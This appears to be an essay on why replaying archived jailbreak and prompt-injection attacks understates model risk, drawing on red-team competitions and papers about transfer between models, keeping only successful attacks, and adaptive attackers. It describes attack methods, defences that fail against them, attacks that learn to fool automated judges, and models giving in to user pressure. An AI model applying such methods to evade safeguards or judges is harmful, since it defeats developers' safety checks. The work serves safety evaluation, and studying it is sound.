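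Differences in how often attacks succeed on each model probably don't fully explain the asymmetry in the competition, though. Ordinary attempts succeeded at most 8.5% of the time on any model, while attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model. Dziemian and colleagues think such attacks exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They also note that participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which may inflate transfer. If participants tried their best attacks from weaker models on Opus 4.5, the ones that succeeded there had already worked on another model.

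### What a weak source model hides

Whatever its cause, this asymmetry means that replaying old transcripts can miss a model's vulnerabilities. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL had a 0% success rate on Opus 4.5, but participants who attacked Opus directly succeeded in 13 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts. A developer with only the Qwen3 VL transcripts might wrongly conclude that Opus was immune.

The archive didn't show this because an attacker who can beat a weak model with a simple attack has little reason to look for one that would also beat a stronger model. The archive therefore consists mostly of simple attacks, and a more robust model can resist those but still be easy to attack in other ways. The replay rate is still a valid lower bound on what the best attacker could do, but it may be far too low to be useful.

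Such an archive can still serve as a regression test, but once its attacks' success rate is near zero, it can't measure further progress. Two new models might both score 0% but differ greatly under live attack.

Transcripts from a robust source have the opposite problem when replayed against a weaker target, because their attacks succeed far more often than a typical attempt would. A rate of 44% to 81% is a fair result only for those attacks.

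An evaluator can't identify weak sources by age or capability alone. In the 2026 competition, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. Zou and colleagues likewise found little relationship between robustness and model size or capability. A better guide is how often live attackers succeeded on each model under the same conditions. Reporting a separate replay rate for each source model would also show whether a low overall rate comes from a robust target or from easy attacks.

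### An old archive that still worked

Attacks on weak models sometimes transfer to stronger ones. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. The attacker sent an email, which the assistant read along with others while answering a user's question. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email that the user had not asked for, with the right recipient and content, without triggering the defences. The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, or on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Participants made 461,640 submissions, and fewer than 1% of those in the main phase succeeded.

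The researchers later replayed attacks on models that had not been in the competition, without adapting them:

| Target model | Replay success rate | Rate on other fixed benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0% to 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | not given |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% | below 5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% | at most 0.2% |

The gap is especially notable for Meta SecAlign because that model was trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the gap to the design of the other benchmarks, which typically combine a few attack templates with many tasks. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, has 84 test cases but only two templates. A defence can learn to recognise such templates and still miss an attack worded differently. The competition's attacks were much more varied, and many read like ordinary work email.

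Selection probably explains part of the gap too. Only about 11% of submissions in the main phase got the assistant to call the email tool, including those that a defence detected, so a 58% success rate on GPT-4o would be surprising unless the replay favoured attacks that had already worked. The templates in other benchmarks may not have been selected for success in this way. The replay also counted every unauthorised tool call, a looser standard than the competition's. The table therefore shows that low scores on the older benchmarks were poor evidence of safety, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human-written attacks.

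These attacks may have transferred to stronger models because participants had to beat both a weak model and systems that detected injected instructions. The organisers strengthened those systems for the second phase. GPT-4o-mini also had some training to prioritise instructions from legitimate sources. An archive's value may therefore depend on the defences around the attacked model as well as on the model itself.

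Success rates changed with the task, even on the same model. When the researchers moved the same attacks from the email assistant to a coding agent, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 58% to 37%. When they used another model to rewrite attacks for new goals, the success rate was 28% for uploading a file and 45% for deleting calendar entries. Replayed attacks can therefore succeed less often on a new product than on the old one simply because they refer to a different setting.

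### Why attacks transfer

One explanation for transfer is that models process text in similar ways internally. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), using 20 open-weight models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks, and sampled ten replies to each attack from every model. A judge scored how harmful and helpful each reply was. They used the average score to measure an attack's strength on the source model, and the highest of the ten scores to determine whether it succeeded on the target model.

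To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. They counted two models as similar if these lists overlapped heavily.

Among the most similar pairs of models, an attack's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well. Transfer varied among less similar pairs and was strong in some. The link between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Because the researchers averaged the two directions for each pair, this result doesn't explain the asymmetry between strong and weak sources.

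A second experiment tested whether similarity causes transfer. In each of three pairs of models, the researchers trained one model to imitate the other's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in its own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. In all three, attacks found on the trained model then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the training used no harmful replies from that model.

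A fall in the success rate of replayed attacks therefore has at least two possible causes. The new model may be more robust, or it may just process text differently from the source model, in which case the old attacks no longer work but new ones might work as well as the old ones did on the source model. The second possibility is more likely when a developer switches to a new base model than when it updates an existing one.

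The result also suggests that an attack that worked on nine of ten tries is more likely to transfer than one that worked once, but many archives record only that an attack succeeded. Measured transfer also depends on the judge. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often counted any non-refusal as a success and so considerably overestimated transfer.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studies adversarial suffixes, which are strings of apparent nonsense that a program optimises on a particular model and adds to the end of a harmful request. The researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models. They studied the suffixes using the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding this direction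 to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

A suffix was more likely to work on a new request if that request activated the refusal direction only weakly on its own, and if the suffix pushed the activations strongly away from that direction. Shifts in other directions were also associated with transfer, but less strongly and to a degree that varied by model. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one mattered little. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

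Here too, suffixes from the harder model to break, Llama 3.2, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen 2.5's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. Perhaps a suffix has to push harder to overcome a stronger tendency to refuse, and that push is more than enough for a weaker model. The four models were small (at most 13 billion parameters), and human attackers rarely write nonsense strings, so this mechanism may not explain the attacks in the competitions.

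### Attacks that don't transfer

How well attacks transfer also depends on their type. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 13 methods to build attacks on four source models, then ran the attacks on three other models. The average success rate on the new models ranged from 3.7% for CipherChat, which writes requests in cipher, to 43.4% for LLM-Adaptive, which optimises its prompts using the source model's token probabilities.

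An attack method's success rate in direct attacks poorly predicted how well it transferred. In separate tests on ten models, GPTFuzzer, which makes variations on known jailbreak templates, succeeded 52.2% of the time on average, and PAP, which uses persuasion, succeeded 48.6% of the time. In the transfer test, GPTFuzzer's success rate was 7.8%, compared with 35.8% for PAP. An archive of template variations could therefore lose most of its effectiveness on a new model, while an archive of persuasive messages that had originally worked about as well kept much of it.

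Unlike the competition organisers, Xu and colleagues measure transfer using every prompt that a method produced for the source model, whether or not it succeeded there. They divide the success rate on the target by the success rate on the source to get a "transfer ratio", which can exceed 1. For a method called DrAttack, the ratio averaged 2.62, even though the success rate on the targets averaged only 11.4%. The researchers suggest that prompts built for a well-defended source may fail there and still succeed on a weaker target. DrAttack also succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the source models, and dividing by such a small number can produce a high ratio.

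Transfer can fail even between two versions of the same model. *Snare* (2026) tested adversarial suffixes on models before and after defensive fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Suffixes optimised on either version had almost no success on the other. A developer who replayed old suffixes after such a patch would see the success rate collapse, but couldn't tell from replay alone whether the patch had made the model harder to attack or only made the stored suffixes obsolete. *Snare* also optimised new suffixes on the patched models, and those consistently failed too.

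## How does keeping only successful attacks distort the result?

Archives of attacks often contain only the successes. The public Scale AI files do, and so did the collections that the organisers of the 2025 and 2026 agent competitions ran on other models. Leaving out failed attempts, which look worthless to a team hunting for weaknesses, can make a new model look safer than the old one even when the two are identical. It also makes the replayed attacks look far more effective than the attempts they came from.

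### One model tested twice

Suppose a team sends 1,000 attack prompts to a model, once each. Of these, 900 are weak and succeed 2% of the time, and 100 are strong and succeed 50% of the time. The team can't tell which are which. It keeps whatever works and later runs the kept prompts again, once each, on the very same model. On average, this happens:

| | Prompts sent | Succeed and enter the archive | Succeed again on the second run |
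|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prompts | 900 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Strong prompts | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **68** | **25.4** |

The archive's recorded success rate is 100% because it includes only successful attacks. On the second run, the rate is 25.4 out of 68, or 37%. A developer who had released a new model in the meantime might credit it with stopping nearly two-thirds of the attacks, even though it is no more resistant than the old one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When cases are picked for an extreme result, that result is usually due partly to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next test.

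The 37% also overstates the success rate of the original attempts, which was only 6.8%. Strong prompts were a tenth of the pool but make up almost three-quarters of the archive.

If *p* is a prompt's chance of success, then

success rate on the second run = average of *p*² ÷ average of *p*,

with both averages taken over all 1,000 prompts. The square appears because a prompt has to succeed once to enter the archive and once more to count. If every prompt had the same 6.8% chance, the archive would succeed only 6.8% of the time on the second run. If every prompt either always worked or never did, the archive would repeat perfectly.

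Real prompts fall in between, and where they fall depends on the model's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies from Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful requests, under 49 different settings. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost never succeeding to succeeding occasionally. An archive recorded at a high temperature should therefore contain more flukes.

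Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in only 5 of 10 attempts on the model it had been developed against. They propose keeping a prompt only if it succeeds several times in a row. In the example, requiring two successes would leave about 25 prompts, nearly all of them strong, with a 49% success rate on a further run. This would remove nearly all the flukes, but it would also discard three-quarters of the strong prompts and move the archive's success rate even further from 6.8%. Trying each prompt up to ten times and keeping any that ever worked would have the opposite effect, leaving about 265 prompts with a 20% success rate on one more try.

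Zhang and Long measured regression to the mean in tests of coding agents in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026). They reanalysed public records of agents attempting tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts. Each pairing of agent and task had at most three runs per condition. In pairings where the agent had scored at least 80% without skills, adding skills seemed to lower the score by 16.1 percentage points. On runs not used to select these pairings, the drop was 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

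Selection can also exaggerate a real effect. For pairings picked because skills appeared to hurt, the loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 on fresh runs.

### A baseline from the source model

Comparing the target model's success rate with the repeat rate corrects this distortion. The repeat rate is how often the prompts succeed again on the model they were recorded against, which is the diagonal of a transfer matrix. It should be measured with the same settings, judge and number of tries as on the target. If the target halves every prompt's chance of success, the 68 prompts succeed 18.6% of the time on it. This looks like an 81% reduction from the recorded 100%, but it is a 50% reduction from the repeat rate of 37%, which is the correct figure.

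Repeating the 68 prompts once gives the baseline a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Repeating them ten times reduces the error to 1.7 points and also shows which prompts first succeeded by luck, because a weak prompt has an 82% chance of failing all ten times, compared with 0.1% for a strong one. The team has to run these repeats while it can still query the source model.

Even with a repeat baseline, the archive doesn't represent the full pool of prompts. On a different target model, the weak prompts might succeed 7% of the time and the strong ones 5%. The attack success rate over all 1,000 prompts would then be 6.8%, the same as on the source model. On the 68 archived prompts it would be 5.5%, against a baseline of 37%. The new model would resist those 68 prompts much better but be no safer against the full pool, because most of the attacks that work on it would be among the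 prompts the team discarded.

### What the failed attempts are worth

The discarded prompts matter even on the source model, because half of the strong prompts failed on their single try and never entered the archive. If the team ran all 1,000 prompts again, about 43 of the 68 expected successes would come from prompts that had failed the first time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise notes that a real model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful reply to the identical request on another try. It recommends that researchers publish records of individual attempts.

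With the failures on file, the evaluator can estimate the success rate for the whole pool:

pool rate = (68 × rate among past successes + 932 × rate among past failures) ÷ 1,000

For the target model that only looked safer, the two rates are 5.5% and 6.9%, and the formula gives the correct 6.8%. Rerunning all 68 successes and a random sample of 200 failures would be enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

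This rate still covers only the attempts people made against the old model and leaves out what they would have tried against the new one. Calculating it also requires records that many teams don't keep. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Is it fair to test models on one model's errors?

Researchers in language understanding argued about a very similar question in 2021. Models had begun to outscore people on the standard tests, so some teams built harder ones from items that a chosen model, called the adversary model, got wrong. The adversary model corresponds to the source model in a replay.

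Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. A new model can outscore the original model on such a test by making fewer errors or just by making different ones, because the test lacks the items that would expose those. The test also leaves out whatever the original model already does well, so it can't detect when a later model has lost those skills. In the extreme case, they note, anyone could make an imperfect model score zero by testing it only on its own errors.

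In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 models and four standard datasets. They used each model in turn as the adversary by training simple classifiers on its internal representation of the items and removing the items that these classifiers reliably got right. Then they tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

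The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The sets were hardest for the model used as the adversary. Apart from the weakest models, which could not fall any further, models dropped several places in the ranking when tested on sets filtered with themselves as the adversary, and none rose.

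The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because, when every model scores close to chance, a handful of items can reorder them. They found similar signs in tests that people had written to fool a particular model, but only two of the models they studied had served as adversaries for those tests, so this evidence is limited. They advise against using the adversary to measure how difficult such a test is.

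Comparing a new model with its predecessor only on attacks that succeeded against the predecessor distorts the result. This exaggerated the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in the replay of the 2026 competition's attacks.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defended adversarial collection in *Dynabench*, which describes a platform where people try to write items that fool a current model and other people check those items. They argued that systems in critical settings must cope with the worst case, while standard tests measure the average one. That argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for reading comprehension, because attackers look for the worst case.

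To keep a test from depending too heavily on one model, they proposed using several models of different designs as adversaries, testing on items from every earlier round, and adding ordinary items. They conceded that they could not account for future models, but thought a varied group of good models was a reasonable stand-in. They also reported that the models failed on 33% to 44% of all the items people had written, depending on the task, including those the models got right in the total. A red team that also counted its failed attacks would avoid the 100% success rate that results from keeping only successful ones.

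The disagreement was narrower than it looks, because Phang and colleagues didn't reject adversarial tests, and Bowman and Dahl supported contests that compare how hard it is to find errors in different systems. In such a contest, attackers target each model separately, so no model is tested on attacks built from another's weaknesses.

Filtering can also select for faulty items, as later work on a much harder test showed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of expert questions whose organisers accepted an exact-answer question only if every screening model got it wrong. Models later answered a few of these correctly, partly because their replies vary from run to run. A question can also stump every model because its official answer is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in the set, and the accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and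 by 30 to 40 points on items that had contained an error.

The equivalent fault in a red-team archive is a reply that the judge wrongly labelled harmful. If 68 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed and the judge also labels 2% of the 932 failures harmful, about 19 false successes enter the archive and make up more than a fifth of it. Most of them fail when replayed, which again looks like progress. Human review of claimed successes, like the checks on the Scale AI attacks, removes some of these.

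### Choosing attacks that break several models

Selecting attacks that work on several models reduces dependence on a single source model. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang and colleagues ran existing attack methods on four small development models to get a large pool of prompts for 200 harmful goals. They scored each prompt by how many of the four models it broke, kept the 500 with the highest scores, and tested these on ten other models. Because those ten models had no influence on the selection, the results on them don't suffer from regression to the mean.

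The researchers also measured how well each set could tell the ten models apart. They counted a pair of models as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their success rates didn't overlap. For single-message attacks, the results were:

| How the 500 prompts were chosen | Average success rate | Pairs of models separated | Goals with at least one prompt | Goals achieved on an average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
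| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% | 66.7% |
| By number of development models broken | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Best prompt for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% | 85.4% |

Selecting prompts by success raised the average success rate by almost 29 points but barely changed the share of goals achieved. The selection favoured easier goals and dropped 45 of the 200 entirely. An archive that keeps only successful attacks probably narrows in the same way, towards the requests the source model was worst at refusing.

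The set also separated fewer pairs of models, 32 of the 45 possible instead of 39. Zhang and colleagues explain that when most prompts break most models, the differences between models shrink. A prompt helps show which of two models is safer only if it breaks one and not the other.

Suppose, for example, that the odds of an attack succeeding are 1.5 times as high on one model as on another. With 500 moderately strong prompts, the success rates might be 50% and 60%, each with a margin of error of a little over 4 points, so the intervals don't overlap. With 500 much stronger prompts, the same odds ratio gives 90% and 93.1%. The margins shrink to about 2.6 and 2.2 points, but the gap shrinks to 3.1 points, so the intervals overlap.

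This trade-off doesn't always appear. In the multi-turn version, choosing attacks by success raised the average success rate from 46.0% to 77.5% and separated 32 pairs of models, one more than random choice did. With only ten models, a difference of a few pairs is weak evidence in either direction. A ranking can also be fairly stable even when the models' intervals overlap. When the researchers built a new single-message set without reusing any of the original prompts, only 4 of the 45 pairs changed order.

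Zhang and colleagues also checked for the unfairness that Phang and colleagues had found. Removing the Llama or Gemma models from the development group lowered the success rates on related test models by 0.2 to 1.6 points. All four changes were in the direction expected from such unfairness, but Zhang and colleagues consider them negligible. The check did not cover the development models themselves, and Phang and colleagues found the largest distortion when a model faced a test built from its own errors.

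An evaluator who mainly wants to compare models can instead keep the attacks whose results differ between models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it distinguishes strong test-takers from weak ones. Many of its 5,255 safety items contributed little because nearly all models passed them or nearly all failed them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) selects the items that give the most information about the models. Both papers tune the selection on some models and check it on others.

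Selection of this kind needs results from several models, and it can reintroduce regression to the mean if the evaluator reuses the runs that guided the selection. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of changes between versions of commercial models, avoided this by using its screening runs only to choose benchmarks and collecting new data for the comparison. The screening covered 11 candidate benchmarks, with ten repeats per item on three models, and looked for items that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

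## How much risk does replay miss when attackers can adapt?

The most direct way to check a replay is to attack the same target model live and compare the two scores. Researchers have done this for many models since 2025. The live attack has nearly always succeeded more often than the replay, sometimes against defences that had looked almost perfect.

Replay misses risk from adaptive attackers for four main reasons. The recorded attacker was responding to replies that the target model doesn't give. A live attacker usually gets many tries, while a replay often allows one. The target may have weaknesses that no recorded attack probes, and its developer may have trained it to refuse the recorded attacks. Live scores also contain errors, because a program that searches for successful attacks also finds responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

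### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compares four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Mitra evolved attacks against each generation in three separate runs using MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that sorts candidate prompts into a grid by their features, keeps the best one found in each cell, and alters those to make new candidates. Mitra then replayed the resulting prompts on the other generations.

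Attacks evolved against Gemma 4 succeeded on it 12.3% of the time, but attacks evolved against other generations succeeded on it only 1.4% to 2.8% of the time. A developer replaying only those attacks would have measured less than a quarter of the live rate. Live attacks also showed that Gemma 3 was weaker than Gemma 2, succeeding 33.7% of the time compared with 19.0%. Replay barely showed this difference, since no archive's attacks succeeded more than 7.9% of the time on another generation.

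The ranking is less certain than the gap. Gemma 2's rate had a standard deviation of 10.6 points across its three runs. Every Gemma 3 run scored higher than every Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 run, but with three runs per model, chance alone would separate two equally robust models this completely one time in ten. Mitra therefore treats the result as directional and does not claim statistical significance.

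The labels are uncertain too. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the replies, and a 70-billion-parameter model that checked a sample confirmed 74% of the harmful labels. Overall agreement between the two was weak, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For agreement to be that low, the larger model must also have labeled many replies harmful that the smaller one had not, so the true rates could be higher or lower than reported.

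The live score comes from prompts optimised against the target, and the replay score comes from prompts optimised against related models, so neither measures how often an ordinary attempt succeeds. An algorithm that keeps its best-scoring prompts may also select some that scored well by chance, so the reported score can be too high unless someone scores those prompts again on new replies.

### How the definition of success changed the gap

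The study's first version, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026), counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. The November 2026 version also requires the judge to call the reply harmful. The change lowered every rate, but it lowered the replay rates much more:

| Target model | Live, any non-refusal | Replay, any non-refusal | Live, harmful only | Replay, harmful only |
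|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 44% to 46% | 33.7% | at most 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.9% | 14% to 18% | 12.3% | 1.4% to 2.8% |

Counting every non-refusal as a harmful success overstated the success rate by a factor of 2 to 3 in the live attacks and 6 to 16 in the replays. The larger gap in the replays makes sense because the algorithm kept prompts that drew harmful replies from one particular model. Another model may not refuse the same prompt but still misunderstand it or give a vague or harmless answer.

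The looser definition made replay look much more accurate than it was. On Gemma 4, the replay rate was roughly half the live rate under the looser definition and less than a quarter of it under the stricter one. Most of the replay successes that seemed to reveal Gemma 3's weakness under the looser definition were harmless.

The choice of judge also changes the score. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested automated judges on 596 human-labelled replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%.

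A replay score and a live score can differ even with perfect labels, because they estimate different things. The gap is informative if readers don't mistake it for measurement error in the replay.

### Fixed tests that newer models pass

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford, 2025) found a larger gap on a task unrelated to harmful requests. It studied self-contradiction, in which a model gives a correct answer and then says it made a mistake because the user objects. The fixed tests were 73 conversations from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark published in February 2024. The live attacker was Qwen3-4B, a small language model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning. It wrote objections, saw how the target responded, and learned to write more effective ones.

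They ran a similar comparison on "inference memory", which tests whether a model ignores a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as a dislike of brown furniture. The table shows how often each method made the target fail. They trained two versions of the attacker, one that writes a single message and one that writes two, and the live rows give the better of the two results for each target.

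| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction, fixed | 20.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Self-contradiction, live | 58.0% | 51.6% | 51.6% | 43.8% | 20.6% |
| Inference memory, fixed | 40% | 40% | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Inference memory, live | 25.0% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 13.2% | 16.2% |

On self-contradiction, the live attack averaged 45%, or about 42% and 39% for the two versions separately. The Llama and Qwen models had stopped giving in to one kind of objection, but on the fixed tests alone they would have appeared to have stopped making this error. About 85% of the fixed tests used mild doubt or suggested another answer. The trained attackers settled on more forceful objections, such as telling the model outright that it was wrong and demanding that it admit this.

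The comparison does favour the live attacker, which was trained on the same 73 conversations used to score it, with a few thousand queries to each target. Its reward was the probability that the target would write that it had made a mistake, and the scoring program looked for the same kind of phrase. The fixed tests were not tuned this way. But real attackers can also practise on the model they want to break, so the failures are genuine even if the size of the gap partly reflects the training.

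In the inference-memory results, by contrast, the fixed tests found more failures than the live attacker did on the three smaller models. There were only 20 fixed tests, so each one is worth 5 percentage points and the difference could partly be chance. Another simple explanation is that people had written the fixed tests with care, while the live attacker was a small model with limited skill. A live attack finds more failures than a replay only if the attacker is good enough. Like a replay, it gives only a lower bound on what the best attacker could do.

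### More tries, or better ones?

Live attackers usually get more tries than a replay allows, so running each recorded attack more often might close part of the gap. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested how much of live attackers' advantage comes from the number of tries and how much from reading the model's replies.

In one experiment, three language models attacked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 21 scenarios, such as one in which the target had to protect a password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see what had happened in earlier ones, while the target received each message in a new conversation. The first message succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of those against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, the success rates had reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

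Across the three targets combined, first messages succeeded about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, 15 tries would have succeeded in at most 5% of contests, but the attackers succeeded in 11.4%. In a direct test on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier tries and the target's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one with the same 15 tries but without that history won none of 36. The sample is small, and the true success rate without the history could be as high as about 8%, but most of the advantage clearly came from the feedback.

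The messages in a recorded attack were shaped by the original model's replies, and Jain and colleagues measured how well such messages work when replayed. They took the messages from 62 successful contests and sent each sequence up to three more times to each of the three targets, stopping at the first success. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time on the model that had originally failed and 11.8% of the time on the other two. About a third of the recorded successes therefore failed to repeat even on the same model, because of luck and a stricter definition of success in the replays. Most of the rest failed when the model changed.

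The 11.8% is about the same as the 11.4% for live contests, even though every replayed sequence had already worked once and the live contests included scenarios in which nobody succeeded. For these attackers, reusing a script that had worked on another developer's model was no more effective than starting from scratch.

A live score also depends on whether the target can see earlier rounds. In a separate experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when each message opened a new conversation, but in only 31.5% when the target could see the earlier rounds. An attacker who starts a new chat after each refusal may therefore do better than one who keeps arguing. Replaying a recorded conversation that includes the failed attempts would miss the effect of starting over.

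*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on more recent Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed attacks disguised each request in six standard ways, such as ciphers and role-play. The strongest adaptive attack used a language model to rewrite the request in response to the target's replies. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges agreed. The fixed attacks succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively.

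Those percentages have different denominators, because the fixed rate counts attempts, six per request, and the adaptive rate counts requests. The fixed attempts succeeded only 80 times on Opus 4.8. Even if each success involved a different request, the six disguises together broke the model on only 1.0% of requests, so the gap remains large.

Adaptation isn't always what matters, though. Franco also tried a method that rewrites each request once in persuasive language, without seeing any replies. It succeeded on 3.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.4% for Fable 5, but on 7.6% for the newer Fable 5.1, compared with 8.8% for the adaptive search on that model. An evaluator could have found most of Fable 5.1's measured weakness with persuasive messages written in advance. The comparison between model versions is less reliable because Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1.

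### When attackers have time and skill

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) went further by giving attackers large budgets and letting them tailor their methods to the defence. It tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

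The attackers used computer search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, so the difference isn't due to faulty automated judging.

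These figures measure what a determined attacker can eventually do, which is the right test for a defence that is claimed to stop such attackers. They don't measure how often an ordinary malicious user would succeed. Most of the defences came from research papers, although one was a commercial Google product, so the gaps may not be the same size for a developer's latest model. But the study shows that a defence can stop nearly all fixed attacks and still fail almost completely against adaptive ones.

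Some other comparisons exaggerate the gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks covered only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. Fixed attacks would probably also have succeeded more often on those 40.

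### Searching also finds the judge's mistakes

The more replies an attacker collects, the more chances the judge has to flag a harmless one. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. If the evaluator counts an attack as successful when the judge flags at least one reply, and the errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail 26% of the time after 15 tries and 87% after 100.

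*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a prompt and keeps any that works. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for the judge's false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting a success.

Adaptive attacks make judge errors worse because they use a judge's scores to decide what to try next, and so may learn what the judge mistakes for harm. In Franco's tests of one such method on Opus 4.8, the five judges confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the attack's own scorer flagged. The confirmed success rate was 7.7%, compared with about 49% by the scorer's count. A fixed set of attacks is less exposed to this error because nobody adjusts the attacks to the judge during the test.

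### Weaknesses outside the archive

More tries won't help if none of the recorded attacks exploits a weakness in the target model. In Mitra's live attacks, cybercrime was the most exploited category on the first three Gemma generations, with success rates of 47% to 83%, but only 2% of cybercrime attacks succeeded on Gemma 4. The success rate for misinformation attacks rose from 17% on Gemma 2 to 80% on Gemma 3, and was still 53% on Gemma 4.

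Successful attacks on Gemma 2 would therefore tend to be about cybercrime, which Gemma 4 almost always resists, and less often about misinformation, where Gemma 4 is weakest. Replaying those attacks would produce a low success rate against Gemma 4 partly because of this mix of subjects. Reporting results by category would help, though Mitra warns that the category rates depend heavily on the judge.

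In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of search on seven models released by several developers in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their program, also called CART, rewrites existing test cases for new settings, tracks which kinds of risk produce failures, and uses more of its remaining budget on those. The researchers compared it with sending the stored prompts unchanged, using the same judge for both.

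CART caused a higher failure rate than the unchanged prompts on every model where both were tested. The gap was largest for agents that use tools, where the unchanged prompts caused almost no failures. On standard tests of harmful requests, CART raised the failure rate of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 by 15 percentage points.

But many of the additional failures were of kinds the collection wasn't built to test. It was built to test harmful requests and malicious tasks, while CART's failures included invented facts, misplaced confidence and refusals of harmless requests. Direct jailbreaks had one of the lowest failure rates. The gap therefore reflects both better attacks and a wider definition of failure. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their rates describe what the search found, not how often models fail in real use, because the program is designed to return to whatever is already failing.

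### When the recorded attacks become training data

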